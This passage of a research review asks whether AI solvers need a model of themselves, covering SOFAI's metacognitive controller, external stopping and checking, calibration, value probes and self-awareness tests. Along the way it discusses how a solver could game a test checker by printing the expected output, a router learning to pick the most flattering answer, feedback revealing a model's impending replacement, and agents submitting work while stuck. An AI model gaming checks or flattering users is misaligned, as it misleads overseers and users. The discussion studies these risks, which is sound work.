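| System | Main experiment: time | Main experiment: reward | Later runs: time | Later runs: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
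| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 1.6 ms | −503 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 101 ms | −158 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 34 ms | −196 |

In the main experiment, SOFAI was faster than the slow solver and found better paths. In the later runs, its paths were worse. Those runs included 60 combinations of settings, and SOFAI was faster in 56 of them but earned a better reward in only one. The time saving looks reliable, but rewards varied widely from path to path, so the better paths in the main experiment may have been due to the particular grids.

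Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues adjusted the module without changing either solver. When they raised its risk aversion from the lowest setting to the highest, it used the slow solver for 34 percent of moves instead of 22 percent, and the average number of broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier application to planning, SOFAI solved a wider range of problems than existing planners, with an acceptable balance between speed and accuracy.

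*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SOFAI-LM, in which the fast solver is a language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters. The metacognitive module checks each answer with an exact test, returns feedback on the errors to the fast solver and prompts it again, up to 15 times. If the fast solver still fails, the module calls the reasoning model. SOFAI-LM solved 42 percent of colouring problems on graphs with 25 points, while the reasoning model alone solved 2 percent. It also fixed 70 percent of faulty Python programs and 73 percent of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37 and 40 percent for the reasoning model.

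These gains come at least partly from the checker. SOFAI-LM had many attempts and received feedback on each, while the reasoning model had one attempt and no feedback. A fairer comparison would give the reasoning model the same checker and the same number of attempts. The paper is also inconsistent about speed, describing the reasoning model as faster on average in one sentence and much slower in another.

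### Has the self-model only moved?

SOFAI supports the view that outside control only moves the self-model. Its designers define the "model of self" as a model of the machine itself. If we count the solvers and the metacognitive module as one system, that system stores information about its own abilities and uses it to guide its behaviour. Cox and Raja also placed an agent's model of itself at the meta level and regarded both levels as parts of one agent.

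However, where an observer draws the boundary doesn't change what the system can do. Byrnes's safety argument was about a system that represents both its own outputs and their effects on the world, and can therefore choose outputs for those effects. A table of success rates in a separate file lets a controller predict that the solver will probably fail at a geometry proof, and then stop it or choose another solver, but the table doesn't enable the solver to choose outputs for their effects.

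It also matters whether people can read the information. They can inspect, correct or delete a table of past results, but finding the same information in a solver's hidden states requires research. In Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an interview in IBM's own magazine, Francesca Rossi of the SOFAI team argues that a separate module lets users audit decisions, trace which solver the system used and change the rules without retraining the solvers. This is a good argument for a module made of readable rules, but a weaker one for a controller that is itself a large neural network, because moving a network outside the solver doesn't make it easier to understand.

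The kind of information also matters. Most of SOFAI's model of self is competence information, such as costs and past rewards, which doesn't represent the machine as something that exists in the world and affects it. But the metacognitive module can also use its models of the world and of other agents. These are harmless in a grid. In a more capable system, a module that combined a record of its own actions, knowledge of other agents and an expected reward would come close to having a self-concept. A designer who wants to avoid this can give the controller only the record of results.

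Finally, the separation depends on whether the solver can use information about itself. SOFAI moves the decision about when to use more computation out of the solver, but its fast solver still has access to its own record, because it chooses moves by reading the model of self. It also reports its own confidence. SATzilla kept its solvers more separate from this kind of information, since none of them could read the running times that the selector used to choose between them.

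If the solver can't use the self-model, the risk may move to the controller. A controller that can output only a number of seconds or the name of a solver has few ways to influence anyone, whatever it represents internally, but a general-purpose language model that writes instructions to the solver has many. If that model also has a self-concept and knows how the solver's answers affect users, the split has recreated the original danger in the controller.

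A narrow controller can still do harm without a self-concept. For instance, a router trained on users' preferences may learn to choose the most flattering solver. This resembles the selection effects that critics raised against Byrnes's oracle. Limiting the controller's outputs and knowledge makes planned manipulation harder, but the designer still has to choose the right training signal.

### What budgets and rejections tell the solver

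A solver that can't read the controller's record may still be able to infer part of it from the controller's decisions. Suppose half of all problems are hard, and the controller gives a large budget to 80 percent of the hard ones and 20 percent of the easy ones. A solver that has these figures and receives a large budget can infer that the problem has an 80 percent chance of being hard, so it gains some of the controller's information about its competence. A silent cut-off avoids this because the solver never receives a budget.

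Rejections give the solver more information about its own performance. Suppose a solver has the same chance of success on every attempt at a problem, and at first treats every possible value of that chance as equally likely. Its expected chance of success is 50 percent before the first attempt and 1/(n + 2) after n rejections, which is about 17 percent after four and 6 percent after 15, the maximum in SOFAI-LM. A frozen solver that starts each problem with an empty context loses this information when the problem ends. If the context carries over, the solver can accumulate a record of its own failures, much like the one the designer had placed outside it.

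Feedback also contains information about the checker. When a program fails in SOFAI-LM's debugging task, the testing service returns the last failed test, with its input and expected output. A solver could use this to fix the fault, or add a line that prints the expected output for that input. Khandelwal and colleagues don't report the second happening, but a solver that sees many rejections has more chances to learn what the checker misses.

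The history of its failures doesn't always help the solver. On the colouring problems, SOFAI-LM did best when its memory of earlier problems contained only the problems and their correct solutions, without the earlier attempts and the criticism of them. When the reasoning model took over a colouring problem, it also did better when given only the problem, without the fast solver's failed attempts. But the failed attempts helped in debugging, where a fix usually changes only a small part of the program.

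A designer can also give feedback that doesn't mention the solver. FunSearch put earlier programs in Codey's prompt in order of score, and Codey could improve them without being told who had written them. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was better at spotting false answers it had not written than its own mistakes, so hiding an answer's source doesn't necessarily make the answer harder to correct.

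The wording of feedback can greatly affect what the solver learns. "Points h and i are connected but have the same colour" contains everything the solver needs to correct a colouring. "Your last answer failed, and a stronger model will replace you after three more failures" also accurately describes how SOFAI-LM works, but it gives the solver information about itself, namely that it is a particular system whose outputs affect what happens to it.

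## What can a solver not do well without a model of itself?

A solver that gets no information about itself may perform worse, even with good outside modules. It may stop too late, misjudge what it can do, trust its own earlier output too much, or learn less efficiently.

### Stopping between checkpoints

Most controllers act only at checkpoints. If a controller can stop a solver only every 1,000 tokens, and the best stopping point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, the solver runs about 500 tokens too long on average. This *checkpoint delay* is almost zero for a routine that monitors itself at every step, like the root-finder.

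More frequent checks shorten the delay but use computation themselves. Suppose the best stopping point comes after T tokens and each check costs as much as c tokens. With a check every N tokens, the total waste is about

cT/N + N/2,

which is smallest when N = √(2cT). For T = 1,000 and c = 5, the controller should check every 100 tokens and will waste about 100 tokens in all. If each check costs as much as 500 tokens, perhaps because it runs a set of tests, the best interval is 1,000 tokens and the waste is also 1,000, as much as the useful work.

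Checking a reasoning model's progress can take very few tokens. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes a model that spent 1,060 tokens working out someone's future age. At several points, the experimenters copied the reasoning so far and prompted for an answer, which took four or five tokens. The answers were 99 at 0 and 128 tokens, 112 at 256, 119 at 384, and 109 at 512, 768 and 1,024. The correct answer was 109, so the model had it by token 512 but continued for another 548 tokens. Checking every 1,000 tokens would overshoot by about 500 tokens on average, so in this case the solver's own choice of when to stop was slightly worse.

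The controller's harder job is to recognise the right checkpoint without access to the correct answer. Stopping after two matching answers would have ended this model's run at 128 tokens with a wrong answer, while waiting for three would have let it run to 1,024. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used a trained probe to detect when a model's answer had become fixed. The probe stopped the reasoning a median of one sentence late and saved 39 percent of the tokens, but it kept only 89 percent of the full accuracy.

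A more cautious rule in *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) saved 12 to 22 percent of the tokens on two mathematics tests without losing accuracy. The rule temporarily adds the marker that ends a model's reasoning, measures how uncertain the next token is, and stops the reasoning once this uncertainty settles. A solver doesn't have to monitor itself to stop at a reasonable time, because a separate small model can take this measurement by reading the solver's text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters determined when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and one with 4 billion did the same for Claude 3.7.

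Redirecting a line of thought is harder, because a controller that can only stop the solver can't repair a mistake. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes a method in which an outside source inserts feedback when the reasoning reaches a transition word. The feedback is an instruction to finish or to fix a gap, and the model continues from there. But the source must understand the reasoning to write this feedback, and on a hard problem that may take nearly as much ability as solving it.

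### Tools, help and long tasks

Decisions such as whether to use a tool, ask for help, delegate or start a long task depend on what the solver can do. An outside module can make these decisions from a record of past results, but only if it receives the relevant information in time.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models a set of tools and 1,076 tasks, 398 of which needed no tools. When GPT-5 had to list the tools it would need, it correctly listed none for 94 percent of these 398 tasks, but when it carried them out, it used none on only 59 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, the figures were 45 and 14 percent. Claude still completed 96 percent of these tasks correctly, so many of its unnecessary tool calls were wasteful but didn't prevent a correct result.

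Unnecessary tool calls can also reduce accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) sampled 1,024 answers to each question to find those that a model answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time without tools. The model's accuracy on these questions fell when it used tools. A controller could use a record of a solver's accuracy without tools to decide when to withhold them on familiar types of question.

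Asking for help is harder to manage from a record. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators hid or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks, and agents could ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39 percent when it had to decide what to ask. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69 to 9 percent.

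Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude's questions covered 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. A controller that reads only the original request would therefore miss most of the gaps.

But these gaps are in the task, not the solver. One request asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. An outside critic that follows the work could notice this while knowing nothing about the solver. A critic could also have caught many of Claude's other failures. In 45 percent of the failures in one category, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

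Current models gain little from monitoring their own work on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 long coding tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks, but the average estimate after it had finished was 77 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell during 97 percent of its attempts, by about as much in the successes as in the failures. Estimates made before the work had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for estimates made afterwards.

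Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. It couldn't improve their AUROC of 0.58. So on long tasks, calibration outside the solver can remove the overconfidence, but neither the solver nor a wrapper that relies on its estimates can identify failures well.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models would turn down work they couldn't do. Each model received nine offers in a row to write a program, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. To maximize expected profit, a model should accept only when its chance of success is above 50 percent. The experimenters chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

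All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the work, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. An outside controller with the same list of wins and losses could have made it accept less work.

Deciding when to delegate depends on the same kind of estimate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* trained solvers to choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. A trained 4-billion-parameter solver's choices on mathematics questions scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrapper can instead sample five answers and measure their agreement, a method that scored 0.78. The trained solver needed only about 151 tokens to decide, so on this test using the wrapper instead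 mainly adds computation.

Moving decisions outside a capable solver can also make it perform worse. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved decisions from six language models to Jev, a separate model that picks from fixed options or returns probabilities. In a simulated household, letting Jev direct the search for objects and decide what to do with them raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 80 to 97 percent. The stronger models were already close to 100 percent and gained nothing. On spreadsheet tasks, having Jev check the results raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0 to 66.4 percent but lowered the other five models' rates. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 87.9 to 81.1 percent.

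In one of those spreadsheets, some cells were supposed to stay blank. Jev rejected the blanks, and GPT-6.1 Sol filled them with the word "Keep", which made a correct result wrong. Having the check outside the solver explains only part of the loss, because an extra check by GPT-6.1 Sol itself also lowered its success rate, to 83.9 percent. When most of a solver's answers are right, a weak checker can be worse than no checker, whether the check is done by the solver or by a separate system.

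Delegating work also loses information. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation didn't consistently improve accuracy. When a task required facts newer than the coordinating model's training data, delegation could greatly reduce accuracy, while the same model did much better when it used the tools directly.

### Reading one's own earlier output

A language model generates each token from the text so far, including its own output. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that this can lead to *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

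Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who is always told where the prize is and opens that box. The records don't include what the expert was told. The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a 50 percent chance of holding the prize, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts that the prize is there.

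Now the model has to choose a box with no information about the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, just as it would have become certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

The mistake is to use the action as evidence. Let θ be the prize's location, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. If an expert acted, the probability of each location is proportional to

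P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle term is the probability that an expert would take that action if the prize were at θ. When the model itself acted without knowing θ, its action is not evidence about θ, so the correct calculation drops this term. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an *intervention*. The model still gives each box a 50 percent chance of holding the prize until it looks inside.

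The delusion can grow over several steps. Suppose each expert statement about the prize is independently right 90 percent of the time. A model that writes "box 1" and treats this as an expert's statement will have 90 percent confidence that the prize is in box 1. If it writes "box 1" again, its confidence will rise to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent, although it has received no new evidence. A long piece of confident reasoning could mislead a model in the same way.

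To avoid this, a system must distinguish what it produced from what it observed. Byrnes's definition of self-unawareness rules out a flag for this distinction. His oracle largely avoids the problem by computing one scenario and stopping, but a solver that works in many steps can't do that. The flag only has to mark some of the text as generated, so it need not amount to a self-concept. An outside controller could add the mark, though the solver would still need training to treat marked text differently. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach this distinction.

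The controller can also remove the cause of the delusion, which is that the expert knew a fact hidden from the model. The delusion disappears when the model's observations reveal that fact. AlphaProof's network, for example, could read the state of the proof from Lean instead of inferring it from its earlier choices. A solver that advises a patient over several weeks doesn't get such a complete description.

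### Errors that an outside view catches

Marking a solver's own output can also backfire. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The *blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

The blind spot is the percentage drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when a mistake appears as its own instead of the user's. For example, a drop from 80 percent of cases to 20 percent would be a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 models that don't write out extended reasoning was 64.5 percent. These models could correct the mistakes but often didn't when the text appeared as their own.

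Tsui traced part of the cause to the models' hidden states. In a Llama and a Qwen model, one direction in the hidden states distinguished text in the user's message from text in the model's reply. Shifting the hidden states towards the user side made both models correct more mistakes. The models therefore already distinguished their own text from the user's, but this made them less critical of their own. By Ortega's argument, they should do the opposite and give their own statements no weight as evidence.

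This favours reviewing the solver's draft from the outside. A controller can present the draft to the solver as someone else's text, or send it to another solver, without giving either solver information about itself.

The 64.5 percent figure comes from mistakes that the experimenter inserted, and the effect is much smaller for natural ones. When models saw their own uncorrected mistakes as a user's text, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Training on 5,306 examples, many with errors and corrections, reduced it by 76 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Relabelling a draft as a user's text is an easy precaution, but most natural errors need a checker with information the solver lacks.

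### Self-prediction as a training aid

A solver might also learn better if it models itself. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs and judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to predict the values in their own hidden layers. For n hidden values a and predictions â, training minimised

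w₁ × (classification error) + (w₂ / n) × (â − a)²,

where the last term adds up the squared errors over all n values, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second term by predicting better or by making its hidden values easier to predict. Both seem to have happened, because the networks became simpler. The weights in their last layer were closer together, and they scored lower on a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Giving self-prediction more importance usually strengthened the effect.

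The simpler networks were about as accurate or slightly less accurate on the two image tasks, and slightly more accurate on the film reviews. Small digit networks failed to learn the main task when self-prediction counted for too much. The comparison was with networks that had no extra task, so it doesn't rule out that an ordinary penalty on large weights would simplify a network just as well as self-prediction.

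No one seems to have directly replicated the finding on a large language model yet. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds on it, but has networks predict the effects of changes to their own structure rather than predict their current hidden values. In reinforcement learning, *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a network to predict its next internal representation, which was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

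A separated solver would probably lose little without this training aid. Self-prediction of this sort doesn't require a self-concept, and a designer can delete the extra outputs after training, as Premakumar and colleagues did before measuring complexity. They suggest, but didn't test, that networks trained to predict themselves should also be easier for others to predict. If so, the method might help an outside wrapper.

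Robots have a stronger reason to model themselves. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) explains that a robot with a model of its own movements can try out actions internally instead of physically testing each one. A designer could put that model in a separate simulator, but the robot's motion planner would still have to use it.

### The case for building metacognition in

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that safer AI needs more metacognition. It focuses on problems that calculation cannot settle, for example because values conflict or the situation is new. People handle these with rules of thumb and stories about causes, which often contradict each other. Metacognition helps them notice missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and reject an absurd result. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist consults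 a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

They expect the same abilities to make AI safer. A system with well-calibrated confidence could focus on the most likely risks, and one with a good model of itself could anticipate its failures. They also doubt that designers can specify the right goals in advance, so a system should recognise when its instructions no longer fit the situation. They point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good.

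A defender of separation can accept most of this and still question whether the metacognition belongs in the solver. Johnson and colleagues themselves list separate controllers, standalone "auditor" modules and debates between independent systems among the ways to build it. An auditor can reject an absurd result even if the solver has no model of itself. The studies of long tasks also suggest that today's models judge their own work poorly, although training may change that.

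The defender can also argue that self-knowledge has dangerous uses. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step could expose the attack, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. In people, wisdom is linked to concern for others, but that link may not hold in machines, which need not share human motives.

Keeping functions outside the solver helps less with explanation and cooperation. Logs can show which module made a decision, but a solver without a model of its reasoning can't report why it chose one argument over another. Cooperation often depends on commitments. The company that runs the solver can make a promise and have a controller enforce it, but only if the controller can check whether the promise is kept.

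### Which tasks lose little and which lose much

Separation does little harm when the problem contains everything the solver needs and a checker can test the result. The clearest case is proving a formal statement, because the solver can start each step from the list of remaining goals without knowing who wrote the earlier steps, how long they took or whether it usually succeeds. Short factual questions and programs with thorough tests also lose little, though the outside modules may use extra computation to sample answers or run checks.

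Lacking a model of itself hurts a solver more on long projects, because the gaps in the task appear gradually and each handover can lose information. An outside log can replace much of the missing memory, as it did for the Fermat proof. A log helps less in research or business planning, where nobody can quickly check whether an idea is still promising.

A solver without a model of itself probably does worst at work where a system's past behaviour changes what it should do next. Suppose an AI agent negotiating with a supplier has promised to reply by Friday. A log can record that "the buyer's agent" made this promise, and the solver could read it as a fact about a third party. But to keep the promise, the system must connect the buyer's agent in the log with the messages the solver is about to write. If the solver makes that connection, it has the beginnings of a self-concept. A controller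 could make the connection by telling the solver to "write the reply due on Friday", but in a long negotiation it would have to do this for every promise, threat and concession, and would end up doing much of the negotiating.

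## Would ordinary training give the solver a self-model anyway?

A solver may acquire a self-model in training even if its design leaves one out, because training keeps whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward. How likely this is depends on the training signal and the kind of self-model. For example, a signal that rewards a network for having information about its own competence may give it no reason to form a self-concept.

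### Why predicting text rewards calibrated probabilities

For each token of its training text, a language model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. Statisticians call a loss *proper* if its average is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The Brier score is also proper. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not proper, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model was 51 or 99 percent confident.

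Training with a proper loss pushes a model toward probabilities that match the actual frequencies. These probabilities predict how often the model's best guess will be wrong, so they contain information about its competence, but the model doesn't need a representation of itself to produce them.

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were trained with a loss of this kind and were still overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to a difference in training practice. Designers of classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on new data has started to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop when it rises.

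### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on the next token doesn't guarantee calibration on the meaning of an answer, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. *Semantic confidence* is the share of samples in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70 percent.

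Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60 percent of the time when its semantic confidence is 70 percent. Training on tokens could correct this overconfidence, because the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities so they add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that training on text finds any correction that is easy to learn.

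The model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the probabilities of whole answers directly. In this example, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − 0.36g and rescale, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will be the most common one. Suppose the model begins with "It's" 60 percent of the time and "Perhaps" the other 40 percent. The most common answer is Paris, which is what 90 percent of the "It's" answers and 40 percent of the "Perhaps" answers mean. The correction lowers the probability of "It's" from 60 to 54 percent.

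To learn this correction, the model must be able to predict what its answer will mean before writing it, but not whether the answer will be right. Using a prediction about its own current output is a limited form of self-monitoring. On simple factual questions, this prediction may require nothing extra, because a network that gives Paris a 70 percent chance of being the capital already has the information to predict that it will say "Paris" about 70 percent of the time.

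The theory implies that calibration should fail when a model can't predict its answer in advance, and that it may not hold when training uses a loss that isn't proper. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. *Base models*, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a word or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters.

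Models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, a version trained on example replies stayed fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, was much less well calibrated.

Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, since a model that needs the reasoning to find its answer can't predict that answer beforehand. On school problems, base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the others was often small.

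Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated, which supports the theory. However, only the link between calibration and corrections has a complete proof, and the theory covers only questions that resemble the training text.

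A wrapper around a base model can therefore get calibrated probabilities for simple questions just by sampling answers. Most solvers people would want to use have had preference training or reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning, so their wrappers still need a record of past results.

### Value estimates depend on the solver

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *value* of a situation is the average reward that a given policy earns from there on. If a solver's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a half-finished solution is the chance that this solver will complete it correctly.

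Suppose two solvers reach the same point in a proof, with identical work so far. Induction would finish the proof, but arguing by contradiction would fail, and neither solver could recover. Solver A chooses induction 90 percent of the time and solver B 20 percent of the time, so the value of this point is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. It would be 1 for an ideal solver, which always chooses induction, so the difference between 1 and 0.2 reflects B's competence.

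A network can output the correct estimate for B, 0.2, without representing B. If further training makes B choose induction half the time, the correct estimate rises to 0.5, and the network can learn this from B's new results alone. An outside controller could learn the same number from a log.

Many training methods use such estimates to judge a result. When B succeeds from a position with a value of 0.2, the result is 0.8 better than expected, so training strongly reinforces B's choice. For A, the same success is only 0.1 better than expected, so the reinforcement is weaker. A designer can keep the estimator in a separate network and delete it after training. But reinforcement learning may also reward the solver for making its own estimates. If B would succeed half the time from a fresh start, it should abandon a position with a value of 0.2 and start over, and a solver that can detect such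 positions will get more reward.

### Signs of success and progress in hidden states

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for value estimates inside language models by training a small network to predict, from a model's hidden states, whether its answer would be right. They could discard more than 99 percent of the network's inputs without losing much accuracy. The predictions were only moderately good before the model had written anything, but by the end of the answer their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

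They also looked for signals of unexpected progress. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, they had the model finish the solution several times and used its success rate as the value at that point. A second probe could predict large changes in this value from a few of the numbers in the model's hidden state. In one example, a hidden-state number peaked when the model found a crucial step, and in another it dipped exactly where the model made a logical error.

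To test whether the solver uses this information, Xu and colleagues set the most important 1 percent of the value-related numbers to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four choices of layer, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, while zeroing random numbers left it at 74.6 percent. Zeroing the value-related numbers in one layer hardly affected two tests of factual recall. They caution that the selected numbers may be large ones the network needs for other reasons, so the damage could have little to do with value.

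The signals also appear in general models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they need not come from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The probes are probably detecting partly how difficult the problem is, because Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states predicted the solver's success in mathematics about as well as the solver's own did.

A solver's progress is separate from its success, since it can be nearly finished and wrong. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided models' reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict which part a token came from, given its hidden state. The best probes were right 30 to 36 percent of the time on three models, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which the probes had not been trained on,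 their accuracy fell to between 13 and 25 percent.

These figures may partly reflect how many tokens the model has written. If most solutions take 5,000 tokens, a probe that detects that the model is at token 300 will usually be right if it predicts "the first tenth", even if the work is going badly. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues accept that their labels can't separate position from real progress. They also trained models to report their progress as a percentage while working. On mathematics, the best model's reports were off by 16 percentage points on average, a smaller error than that of estimates based only on position and typical length.

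Graves's halting unit is clearer evidence that training on a task can produce self-monitoring, because networks learned to use it on problems such as counting ones, with no text about computers or AI in their training data. But Graves built the unit into the networks, whereas nobody designed the value and progress signals in language models.

### Where a self-concept could come from

A language model trained on a large part of the internet has to predict news about AI companies, manuals for chatbots and stories about robots. It will do this better if it represents AI systems as things in the world with makers and users. That is still third-person knowledge, like what Byrnes's oracle could learn about the AI project in Mexico, and it doesn't include which of these systems is producing the current text.

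Training a model as an assistant can connect its description of AI systems with the text it writes. Developers write or select replies in which "I" refers to a language model with a particular name and maker, and training makes such replies more likely. Instructions at the start of a conversation can supply the same facts.

The resulting self-description may involve no self-monitoring. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network most language models use, just because it learned to in training. The training text also contains many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can imitate introspection whether or not it can introspect. A useful test must therefore require information that the model couldn't have learned from text about AI in general.

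### Describing behaviour learned in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tried this by *fine-tuning* models, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They used examples that showed a behaviour but never described it, then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They taught models to prefer risky bets, write insecure code, or get another person to say a secret word, then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

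Bozoukov and colleagues trained a behaviour into each model by making a very small change to one layer. The models then described that behaviour correctly in 100 percent of answers for risky bets, 85 percent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 percent for two secret words. Replacing the change with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden states, produced nearly the same self-descriptions.

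It is therefore plausible that a vector pushing a model towards risk could make it both choose risky bets and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The model wouldn't have to inspect its behaviour or connect it to a lasting self. The vectors were also specific to one behaviour. Those learned from risky bets produced correct descriptions of insecure code in only 18 to 22 percent of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "personas" for different contexts instead of developing a unified self-awareness.

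Later results have been mixed. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them harmful, and as less harmful after further training had corrected them, though the effect was weak in models fine-tuned on code. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training taught a model to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, but its score for listing the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its self-reports on other questions were still more accurate than a probe of its hidden states, so the problem may lie in listing the constraints on request.

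Fine-tuning for one strong tendency is an easy case. *Strangers to Themselves* covers ordinary behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. It compares, across 12 models and nine tests, ways of predicting in which situations a model will show the behaviour more often. The correlations are averages, and 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
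|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about "you" made the predictions more flattering but not more accurate. Models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at predicting themselves than much smaller ones. These models evidently apply a description of AI assistants to themselves, as one would expect if the description comes from text about AI. They may have a self-concept, but it contains little information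 about the particular model.

### Detecting injected thoughts

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could report a change to their hidden states that left no trace in the text. To represent a word such as "bread", he recorded the hidden states after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added the resulting vector to its hidden states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

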